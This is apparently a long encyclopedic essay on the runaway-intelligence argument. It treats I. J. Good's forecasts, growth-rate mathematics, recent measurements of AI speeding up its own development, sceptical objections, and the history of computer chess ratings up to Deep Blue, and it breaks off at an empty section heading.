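# Steady AI progress and the runaway-intelligence argument, from the 1960s to 2026

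## The runaway argument and the meaning of steady progress

An intelligence explosion, or "runaway", is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce better AI systems, each gain speeds up the next, and capabilities end up far above those of people. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in print in 1965, and several generations of researchers have since argued that ordinary AI progress will eventually set one off. It had not happened as of December 2026. Whether it still could is an open question, which has become more pressing in the past few years because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors.

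Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do, and superintelligence means a machine far better than the best people at practically all of that work. The proposed route from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their successors. Writers define this phrase differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reserve it for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where people still do almost all the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense suits the historical record better, because it covers a company that uses AI to build better AI even if no runaway follows. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points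 out, human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and computing equipment can form the loop together, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

### The argument in three steps

Stripped of its variations, the argument runs as follows.

1. Progress on a known research track continues. (A research track is an established line of AI work with its own methods and its own measure of progress, such as chess programs or large language models.)
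2. At some point machines become able to do AI research.
3. From then on each gain speeds up the next, because a better machine is also a better AI researcher.

A popular version of the argument appears in Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. She begins with machines beating people at chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and poker in 2017, and then with language models beating them at a widening range of tasks. If this continues, she argues, machines will eventually outdo people at every cognitive task, including AI research. A company with such a machine would have every reason to use it to develop the next model. It could also run a great many copies, since training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it. Hastings-Woodhouse grants that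 the run of defeats by itself implies only that machines will gradually overtake people, one capability after another, so an explosion would require something more.

The case for continued progress rests on trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured trend will continue. The runaway argument depends instead on the returns to research effort, meaning how much further progress a given increase in effort produces. A graph of past improvement is only indirect evidence about those returns, because people did nearly all of the research behind it.

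In an example that Ord retells from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years until AI takes over the engineering. The next doubling still takes two years. The AI engineers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Before the handover, an observer would see only regular two-year doublings. They would see the same doublings in a world where machines never learn to do the engineering, or where they do but each doubling becomes so much harder that it still takes two years.

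The argument therefore depends on a trend continuing until the handover and then breaking. Sixty years of data confirming continued progress do not confirm that gains will start to feed on one another, and even a perfectly regular trend up to the handover is no evidence that it will stay regular afterwards. Ord considers Solomonoff's example instructive but impractical, because faster chips have required more and more labour and capital, and a factory can only bring out a new generation so quickly.

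### Why "linear" depends on the scale

Both sides of the debate often describe progress as steady, and some call it linear. A trend is linear when it forms a straight line on the chosen scale, so whether progress counts as linear depends largely on the scale.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the system completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the 50% horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a system started with a horizon of one hour and its successors kept to that pace, the horizon would double 24/7, or about 3.43, times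 in two years, reaching about 10.8 hours.

| Months elapsed | Time horizon in hours | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 3.43 |

On ordinary graph paper this is a steepening curve, because the first seven months add one hour and the third seven months add four. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours are evenly spaced, so the same numbers form a straight line. Both graphs are correct, and one reader can call the progress explosive while another calls it steady without disagreeing about the facts.

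Chess has caused the same confusion. Players are usually rated in Elo points, which are based on who beats whom, and chess programs have gained points at a roughly constant rate. But an Elo rating is in effect a logarithm, as Ord explains, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), raises a similar problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research with capability as the exponential of the index, so a constant gain in points per year counts as exponential growth.

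A change of pace is harder to explain away. *METR Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate, from models released in 2024 and 2025, in which the horizon doubles about every three and a half months. That is roughly a tenfold increase per year, against 3.3-fold under the older estimate. At the newer rate, the imaginary one-hour system would reach about 116 hours in two years. On the logarithmic graph the newer trend is still a straight line, but twice as steep, and the bend where it leaves the older line would be visible on any smooth scale. The size of the change, however, depends on how progress is measured. A research speed-up is the number of times faster AI progress runs than in a stated earlier period, and "twice as fast" over a year could mean twice as many doublings, twice as many index points, or something else.

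Even if an AI system's time horizon became infinite, the system would not necessarily be superintelligent. Ord observes that an infinite horizon would mean only that the system does one kind of task with perfect reliability. It could still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

### Fast progress, sudden jumps and runaways

People often conflate three things that can occur separately. One is fast progress. Capabilities may rise very quickly as long as companies keep adding resources. They have added a lot, with training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) growing four- to fivefold per year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Even very fast growth of this kind can stop when the spending stops.

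A sudden jump is a break in the level of performance. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the rise in scores on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, from 2% with OpenAI's o1 to 25% with its successor, o3, within three months. A new method can produce such a jump once without changing the later rate of progress. A runaway could begin without a visible jump, as a gradual increase in the growth rate.

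A runaway differs from other progress in that it sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing for this by holding outside inputs fixed, chiefly human labour and computing power, and asking whether progress still accelerates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies much the same test to explosions driven by software. For progress to accelerate under these conditions, a 1% improvement in the technology must raise the flow of further improvements by more than 1%. If it raises the flow by less than 1%, growth slows unless someone adds researchers or chips. At exactly 1%, growth continues at a constant rate.

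Passing this test at one moment does not guarantee passing it later. AI may be very good at improving one component of a model and much less good at improving the others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts". If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for instance, its efficiency can at most double. The spurt then ends unless AI also learns to improve the components that limit overall progress.

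Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in how much acceleration they require. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only when capabilities reach infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical idealisation. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% of respondents gave at least an even chance to technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in less than five years. Ord argues that the infinite version is much harder to obtain than economic models suggest, because the time one AI system needs to produce its improved successor, called the generation time, must shrink rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, capabilities cannot reach infinity on a particular date, but they can still grow faster than any exponential, so the distinction may offer little reassurance in practice.

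As of December 2026, AI has solved famous open problems and speeds up its own development. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI itself. But no self-sustaining runaway has occurred, and human researchers still control the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nobody has held computing power and staff fixed to test whether the acceleration would continue without increases in either.

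### Three explanations of the record

The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that AI researchers remain divided over whether recursive improvement would end in an explosion. Those who try to explain why none has happened so far tend to give one of three answers. The answers are compatible, and the right one may differ between chess programs and language models.

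The condition for a runaway may not hold yet. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where a small improvement in AI's research ability adds enough productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Crossing it depends on the whole research system, and no particular level of intelligence guarantees it. AI can speed up research below the threshold, but the speed-up becomes self-reinforcing only above it. If research is still below the threshold, we would expect decades without a runaway even if one is coming.

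An explanation that fits any past without a runaway is hard to test, but Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the distance to the threshold. They start from estimates that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so that efficiency grows in step with effort. Across past models, a 2.7-fold increase in effective computation goes with about 6.5 more points on the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by about the same factor, or about 15% per point. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of only 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is itself probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough, and they think the return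 per point has been rising. The calculation also appeared before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

A more sceptical answer is that a trend may continue indefinitely without ever producing a machine that can take over AI research, because the trend measures the wrong skill. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years after Good, no design has shown sustained, open-ended improvement of itself without human direction, and people still make the choices that matter at every stage of training. The speed-up of 2026, which came after the essay, weakens its claim that nothing has accelerated, but the worry about skills remains. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord thinks that performance may level off where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues likewise allow that narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient,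 may accelerate while broader ones lag.

The remaining answer accepts that the loop exists but holds that other factors slow it down. One is that ideas become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required an ever larger research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI algorithms find a similar pattern when they leave out the extra feedback from AI doing research. Another is that some tasks remain bottlenecks. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people needed as long as before for the remaining tenth, the project would go only ten times faster. Similarly, in Tadepalli's model, making automated researchers more efficient eventually stops helping unless AI also becomes able to do more of the tasks. Experiments also need computing power, and training needs data. People who expect a runaway reply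 that better algorithms can get much more out of a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within the next twelve months, but its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they got more detailed information, and they say they are not confident in the result.

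## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion and gave a series of dates by which he expected one. He put the argument in its familiar form in 1965, but the idea is older. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), IBM's printed version of a lecture he gave there in December 1958, ends with an "explosion" in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he traced the idea to a book review he had published in 1951.

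### The argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

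Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, since a machine that outdid people at everything except machine design would not meet it. Getting from better machines to an intelligence explosion requires a further premise, which Good took for granted, that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If the first improvement added one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, every machine would improve on its predecessor, but the total gain would never reach two units.

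Good also needed a reason to think that anyone could build the first machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but argued that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

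Good's 1962 essay has a longer version of the same step. The main problem, he wrote, is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce that of the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In both versions, Good assumed that intelligence rises steeply with spending once the basic design is right. He offered this as a guess and had no measurements to support it.

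### The route through the brain

Good thought the designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that become active together. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which several assemblies can share. In recall, a clue activates some subassemblies, which help activate the assembly for the memory the clue belongs to. He thought recall was the brain's most impressive feat. A computer of the 1960s could already store the ten million statements a person might learn in a lifetime, but finding the relevant one quickly was harder.

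Good inferred that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, and that it would probably contain a very large artificial neural network. Each unit might carry a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and two units would be connected when tuned to nearly the same frequency. People would train the network by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. The strength of each connection would have a limited number of levels, with a small chance of rising one level after successful use and falling one level after long disuse. The machine would need to use language very well, but its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand, because the network could learn meanings from experience.

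This describes some features of present-day AI fairly well. Language models are large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, and their developers use reinforcement in training them. But the developers did not first work out how the brain recalls things, and the subassembly theory played no part in their work. Good had allowed for this possibility in the IBM lecture, where he noted that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that a large enough network with random connections would contain every circuit they could ever need.

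Some contemporaries doubted this, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1963 article in which Shannon wrote that simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while the brain had about ten billion, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements even if they had them. Without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, he expected no spectacular results from this line of research for a decade or two. The brain actually has about 86 billion neurons. Good had estimated that simulating every neuron would cost $100 billion, at $10 each, so the correct count would have raised his estimate to $860 billion.

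### Four forecasts

Good attached dates to the argument four times in eleven years.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosive development of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
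| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's 1959 estimate was conditional on somebody building the artificial brain within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for the machine, "for what it is worth", and estimated that it would cost about $500 million, a figure that could be ten times too high or too low. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) gives only "within a few decades", but Muehlhauser found a more precise date, 1994, in the text. Good's estimate of the time remaining had therefore grown from sixteen years in 1962 to twenty-four in 1970.

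Good had some basis for his optimism about hardware. In 1965 he expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and processors reached that speed around 2000. But he had no comparable trend for machine intelligence. In his 1962 essay he mentioned programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, and predicted that work on AI would grow exponentially for about eight years. The evidence for neural networks, in which he placed his hopes, was thin. His IBM lecture was about the perceptron, an early neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good reported that Rosenblatt had apparently withdrawn his theorems, that nobody had properly published the experimental results, and that the device was rumoured to be able to tell squares from circles.

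Good extrapolated from faster components to machines that think, without evidence of how much speed a thinking machine would need. Computers kept improving long after 1978, but the ultraintelligent machine had not arrived by then, by 2000, or by 2004, the end of the range given in the last forecast.

### What failed and what remains untested

Good made two separate claims. He predicted that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine by a certain date, and he was wrong. He also claimed that if somebody built such a machine, an intelligence explosion would follow. Nobody had built a machine that met his definition by December 2026, so the second claim is untested, and neither his missed dates nor the six decades since 1965 are evidence for or against it.

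Good's 1959 wording is easier to compare with events. He required only a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one, and said an explosion would then "clearly" occur. AI systems now do part of this work, and progress has sped up without running away. But Good did not specify how good the machine had to be, so his defenders can answer that today's systems still fall short, which makes the claim difficult to refute.

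Another of his predictions did fail. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and that people would therefore go very quickly from having no very good machine to having very many excellent ones. Computers instead became useful at one task after another over several decades. Good would have welcomed this, because he hoped that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

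Good had also considered that he might be wrong about the whole sequence. In 1962 he wrote that machines might hit a ceiling and be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, but for a long time this fallback described AI better than his main forecast did.

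### How fast the gains must grow

The premise that Good left out, about whether improvements shrink, is easier to examine with an equation. Let A be a measure of AI capability and let its rate of growth depend on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the pace and r describes the returns, so that doubling A multiplies its rate of growth by 2^r. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is r = 1, where the percentage growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls over time, though A keeps rising. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a definite date.

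With k = 1 per year and A = 1 at t = 0, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5, where t is in years.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last row. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and the second about fourteen. With r = 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months, the second five months and the third three and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

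After three months the highest value is only about 3% above the lowest. Few measures of AI capability are accurate enough to detect that difference, and an observer would not know k in advance either. If we adjust k so that all three curves pass through exactly 1.284 at three months, they still reach 2.35, 2.72 and 3.56 after one year, and the steepest still becomes infinite after about two years and seven weeks. An observer could distinguish the values of r clearly only once A had grown by a large factor, so the early data would give little warning.

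A good fit over a long period doesn't show that a trend will continue, either. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the r > 1 type to the population figures, and it reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

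### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a fixed power of A. If the growth rate is instead f(A), a small increase dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity, and if the total is infinite, the singularity never happens.

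His main example is dA/dt = A log A. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so A is finite at every date. Starting from A = e (about 2.718), capability would reach about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. As long as progress is continuous, only a narrow range of functions grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite at a finite date, and ordinary diminishing returns could easily push a real process out of that range.

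The range becomes much wider once we account for AI systems arriving in generations. Consider dA/dt = A² with A = 1 at the start. In continuous time, A becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that each system takes a year to build its successor and adds A² to its own level. The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and by the fifth year A exceeds three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite and would be however steep the returns were, because only a finite number of year-long generations fit into a finite time.

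Reaching infinity by some date therefore requires infinitely many generations before it, so generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but too slowly, and their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, a constant gain of one unit of capability per generation is enough, because there are infinitely many generations.

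Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. He sketches a plausible course in which research starts at the human pace, accelerates as automation shortens the generations, grows exponentially at a much faster rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Growth rates that climb from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% would be alarming, but they would fit this course as well as they would fit growth toward infinity. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the returns at levels nobody has reached.

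None of this counts against Good, because he explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and he did not mention infinity. Ord also warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Why the gains might shrink

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption about growth. He considers a strong form of the hypothesis, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that few processes behave like this for long, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence.

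Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the United States yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the same pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry added people and money as the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

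The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that only a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, from average people, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad raises two objections, and both seem right. The comparison is a single example from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and did not invent computers.

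Economists have a better reply, which accepts that ideas get harder to find. In a standard growth model that Ord adapts, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero rules out even exponential growth. But suppose AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling A then doubles L, so the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β. For example, if λ is 0.75, r is 1.25 when β is 0.5 and 0.75 when β is 1.

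Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero. His conclusion holds only if β is larger than λ and stays larger, which is harder to show. That is also hard to refute, because estimates of both numbers are rough and the outcome changes completely where they are equal. The model also describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and more labour of the same quality is not the same as greater intelligence.

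The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to show that r could be well above 1. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, so r = 2. To justify the falling difficulty, Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort in fact grew greatly, as the eighteenfold decline in research productivity shows.

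Thorstad also objects that progress could hit bottlenecks, since mines, chip factories and power stations, for example, take time to build. Bostrom lists several ways to improve an AI system, including better software, more training data and more hardware, so a shortage of one may leave the others open. Thorstad thinks these are plausible ways to make progress, but that nobody has shown they are powerful enough to cause an explosion. The disagreement is partly about what would count as an explosion. If a bottleneck limited research to ten times its old pace, there would still be the constant speed-up that Ord regards as dangerous.

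Physical limits will eventually end any growth. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. But such limits matter to the argument only if they are close to the human level, which Good had given a reason to doubt. In 1962 he suggested that human intelligence may be limited because neurons can't be smaller without too much noise and heads can't be larger without making the body top-heavy, and neither constraint applies to a machine. Ord notes, however, that an intelligence explosion could stall far below the limits of physics because of too little training data or flaws in the system that started it.

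Thorstad's last objection applies most directly to Good's forecasts because it concerns the step from hardware to intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth.

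One answer is that the gains in chess and Go look linear only because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Another, which emerged after he wrote, is that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. But they cover a limited range of tasks, and their growth reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, so they do not show what hardware alone can achieve. Good's assumption that twice the money would turn human-level intelligence into ultraintelligence is still a guess.

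### The comparison with human evolution

Defenders of the runaway argument, notably the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also appeal to human evolution. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cells. It grew to this size gradually, over a few million years. Yet people have built cities and computers, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones. A moderate increase in brain size, with some changes in organisation, accompanied an enormous increase in ability, which is the reverse of what Thorstad finds in computing. Natural selection also does not seem to have needed ever more effort for each improvement. If so, gradual improvement in AI could have sudden consequences as AI passed through the human range of ability.

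Good's lizard argument is an early version of this reasoning. He observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, and inferred that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the lizard. In the IBM lecture, he had listed reasons why an artificial brain might be hard to build. One was that a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a human's, but this equally suggests that the last step to human ability need not take much extra hardware.

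The timing of human history weakens the argument. People with brains about as large as ours lived for some two hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and most of the change in what humans can do came later, without further brain growth. Language and accumulated knowledge probably explain much of it. A new AI system can already draw on that knowledge, so it may not get the same boost. Natural selection also did not specifically favor scientific ability and may have left easy gains in it until late, whereas AI developers pursue that ability deliberately and are likely to find the easy gains early.

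Even if we fully accept the comparison, it is about how much ability a better brain brings. The runaway argument also requires better brains to produce the next improvement faster. Human evolution contains no example of this, because our ancestors did not design their children's brains.

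## Computer chess, 1957 to 1997

I. J. Good had no measure of machine intelligence to extrapolate from, but computer chess researchers could measure their own progress. They had a clearer goal than most AI researchers and advanced toward it more steadily over forty years, until a machine beat the world champion in 1997.

### Simon's forecast

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted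 that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon had little evidence for his predictions. He based them on existing programs and the speed of research, but warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of theorems. Another program played a fair game of draughts, and several could play rudimentary chess. These were first attempts, and there was no series of results from which anyone could have calculated a rate of progress. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, and AI took even longer to prove important new theorems.

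Chess mattered to these researchers because they thought it would lead to other kinds of machine intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe the belief that a few great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, and that researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them to other problems. On this view, building a machine that mastered chess would be most of the work of building one that could do science, including AI research. Claude Shannon had been more careful in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or to narrow their idea of what thinking is.

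### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the usual scoring system, which counts in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The program then adjusts the total for features such as far-advanced pawns, pieces with many available moves and a badly protected king.

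The program picks the move that will leave it best off if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. A deeper search applies the same rule at every level. This is difficult because there are so many positions to examine. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 moves per position, there are about 1.5 million possible sequences after four plies (a ply is one move by one player) and 1.8 billion after six.

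Programs therefore skip, or prune, much of the search. Suppose that move A will leave the program three pawns ahead even after the best reply. The program then considers move B and finds a reply that leaves it only two pawns ahead. It can drop B without checking any other replies, because the opponent's best reply to B will leave it at most two pawns ahead. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice. In the best case, it reduces the number of positions searched to roughly its square root, so a six-ply search examines tens of thousands of positions instead of 1.8 billion. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

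Other shortcuts are risky. Searching unpromising moves less deeply can bring the multiplier below 2, but the program may then need to search several plies deeper to find a strong move. Programs also look further ahead along sequences of captures and checks, because counting the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading.

### Forty years of ratings

The Elo system predicts results from differences in rating. If a player's rating is x points above the opponent's, the player should score this fraction of the available points, with a draw counting as half:

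1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten game points for every one the opponent scores. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them. A beginner has a rating of around 800, a master 2,200 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. Garry Kasparov, the champion the machines eventually beat, peaked at 2,851.

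Early ratings of programs are rough. The first figure below comes from a graph in *ROBOT* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI Impacts reported in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that it could not find his source. Regan estimated the figures for Chess 4.7 and Deep Blue by having a strong modern program judge their moves. His margins of error are ±490 points for Chess 4.7 and ±190 for Deep Blue.

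| Period | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Alex Bernstein's program | About 800 | Moravec's graph |
| 1960s | Various | Up to about 1,200 | Common estimates |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | About 2,120 | Quality of moves |
| Early 1980s | Belle, Cray Blitz | Above 2,200 | Provisional ratings |
| 1988 | HiTech | Above 2,400 | Games against people |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,552 | Games against people |
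| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2,850 | Quality of moves |

By Moravec's figures, programs gained about 1,900 rating points in forty years, or a little under 50 a year. To meet Simon's predicted date, they would have had to gain about 190 a year. David Levy, a strong player, judged the pace much better than Simon did. He bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won.

Experts still disagreed widely when computers were close to beating the world chess champion. Regan recounts that in 1990 Hans Berliner, who built HiTech, and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other designers of Deep Thought expected deeper search to bring a rating of 3,400. Its successor, Deep Blue, ended up between the two predictions. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess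 in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Jonathan Schaeffer wrote that conventional methods would not be enough to beat the champion in a match for a long time to come. In the same publication, Tony Marsland allowed up to twenty-five years for a computer to win a twelve-game match.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. A straight line from a rating of 800 in 1957 through Deep Thought's 2,552 in 1988 reaches Kasparov's peak rating in 1993, four years before that match. The 1957 rating is uncertain, so some of that accuracy is luck, but the line predicted the date better than several of the people who knew the programs best.

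Winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts reports that the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. The best program in July 2020 was rated 3,558, so after passing the best human players, programs gained about 47 points a year, almost the same rate as before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

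### What computing power bought

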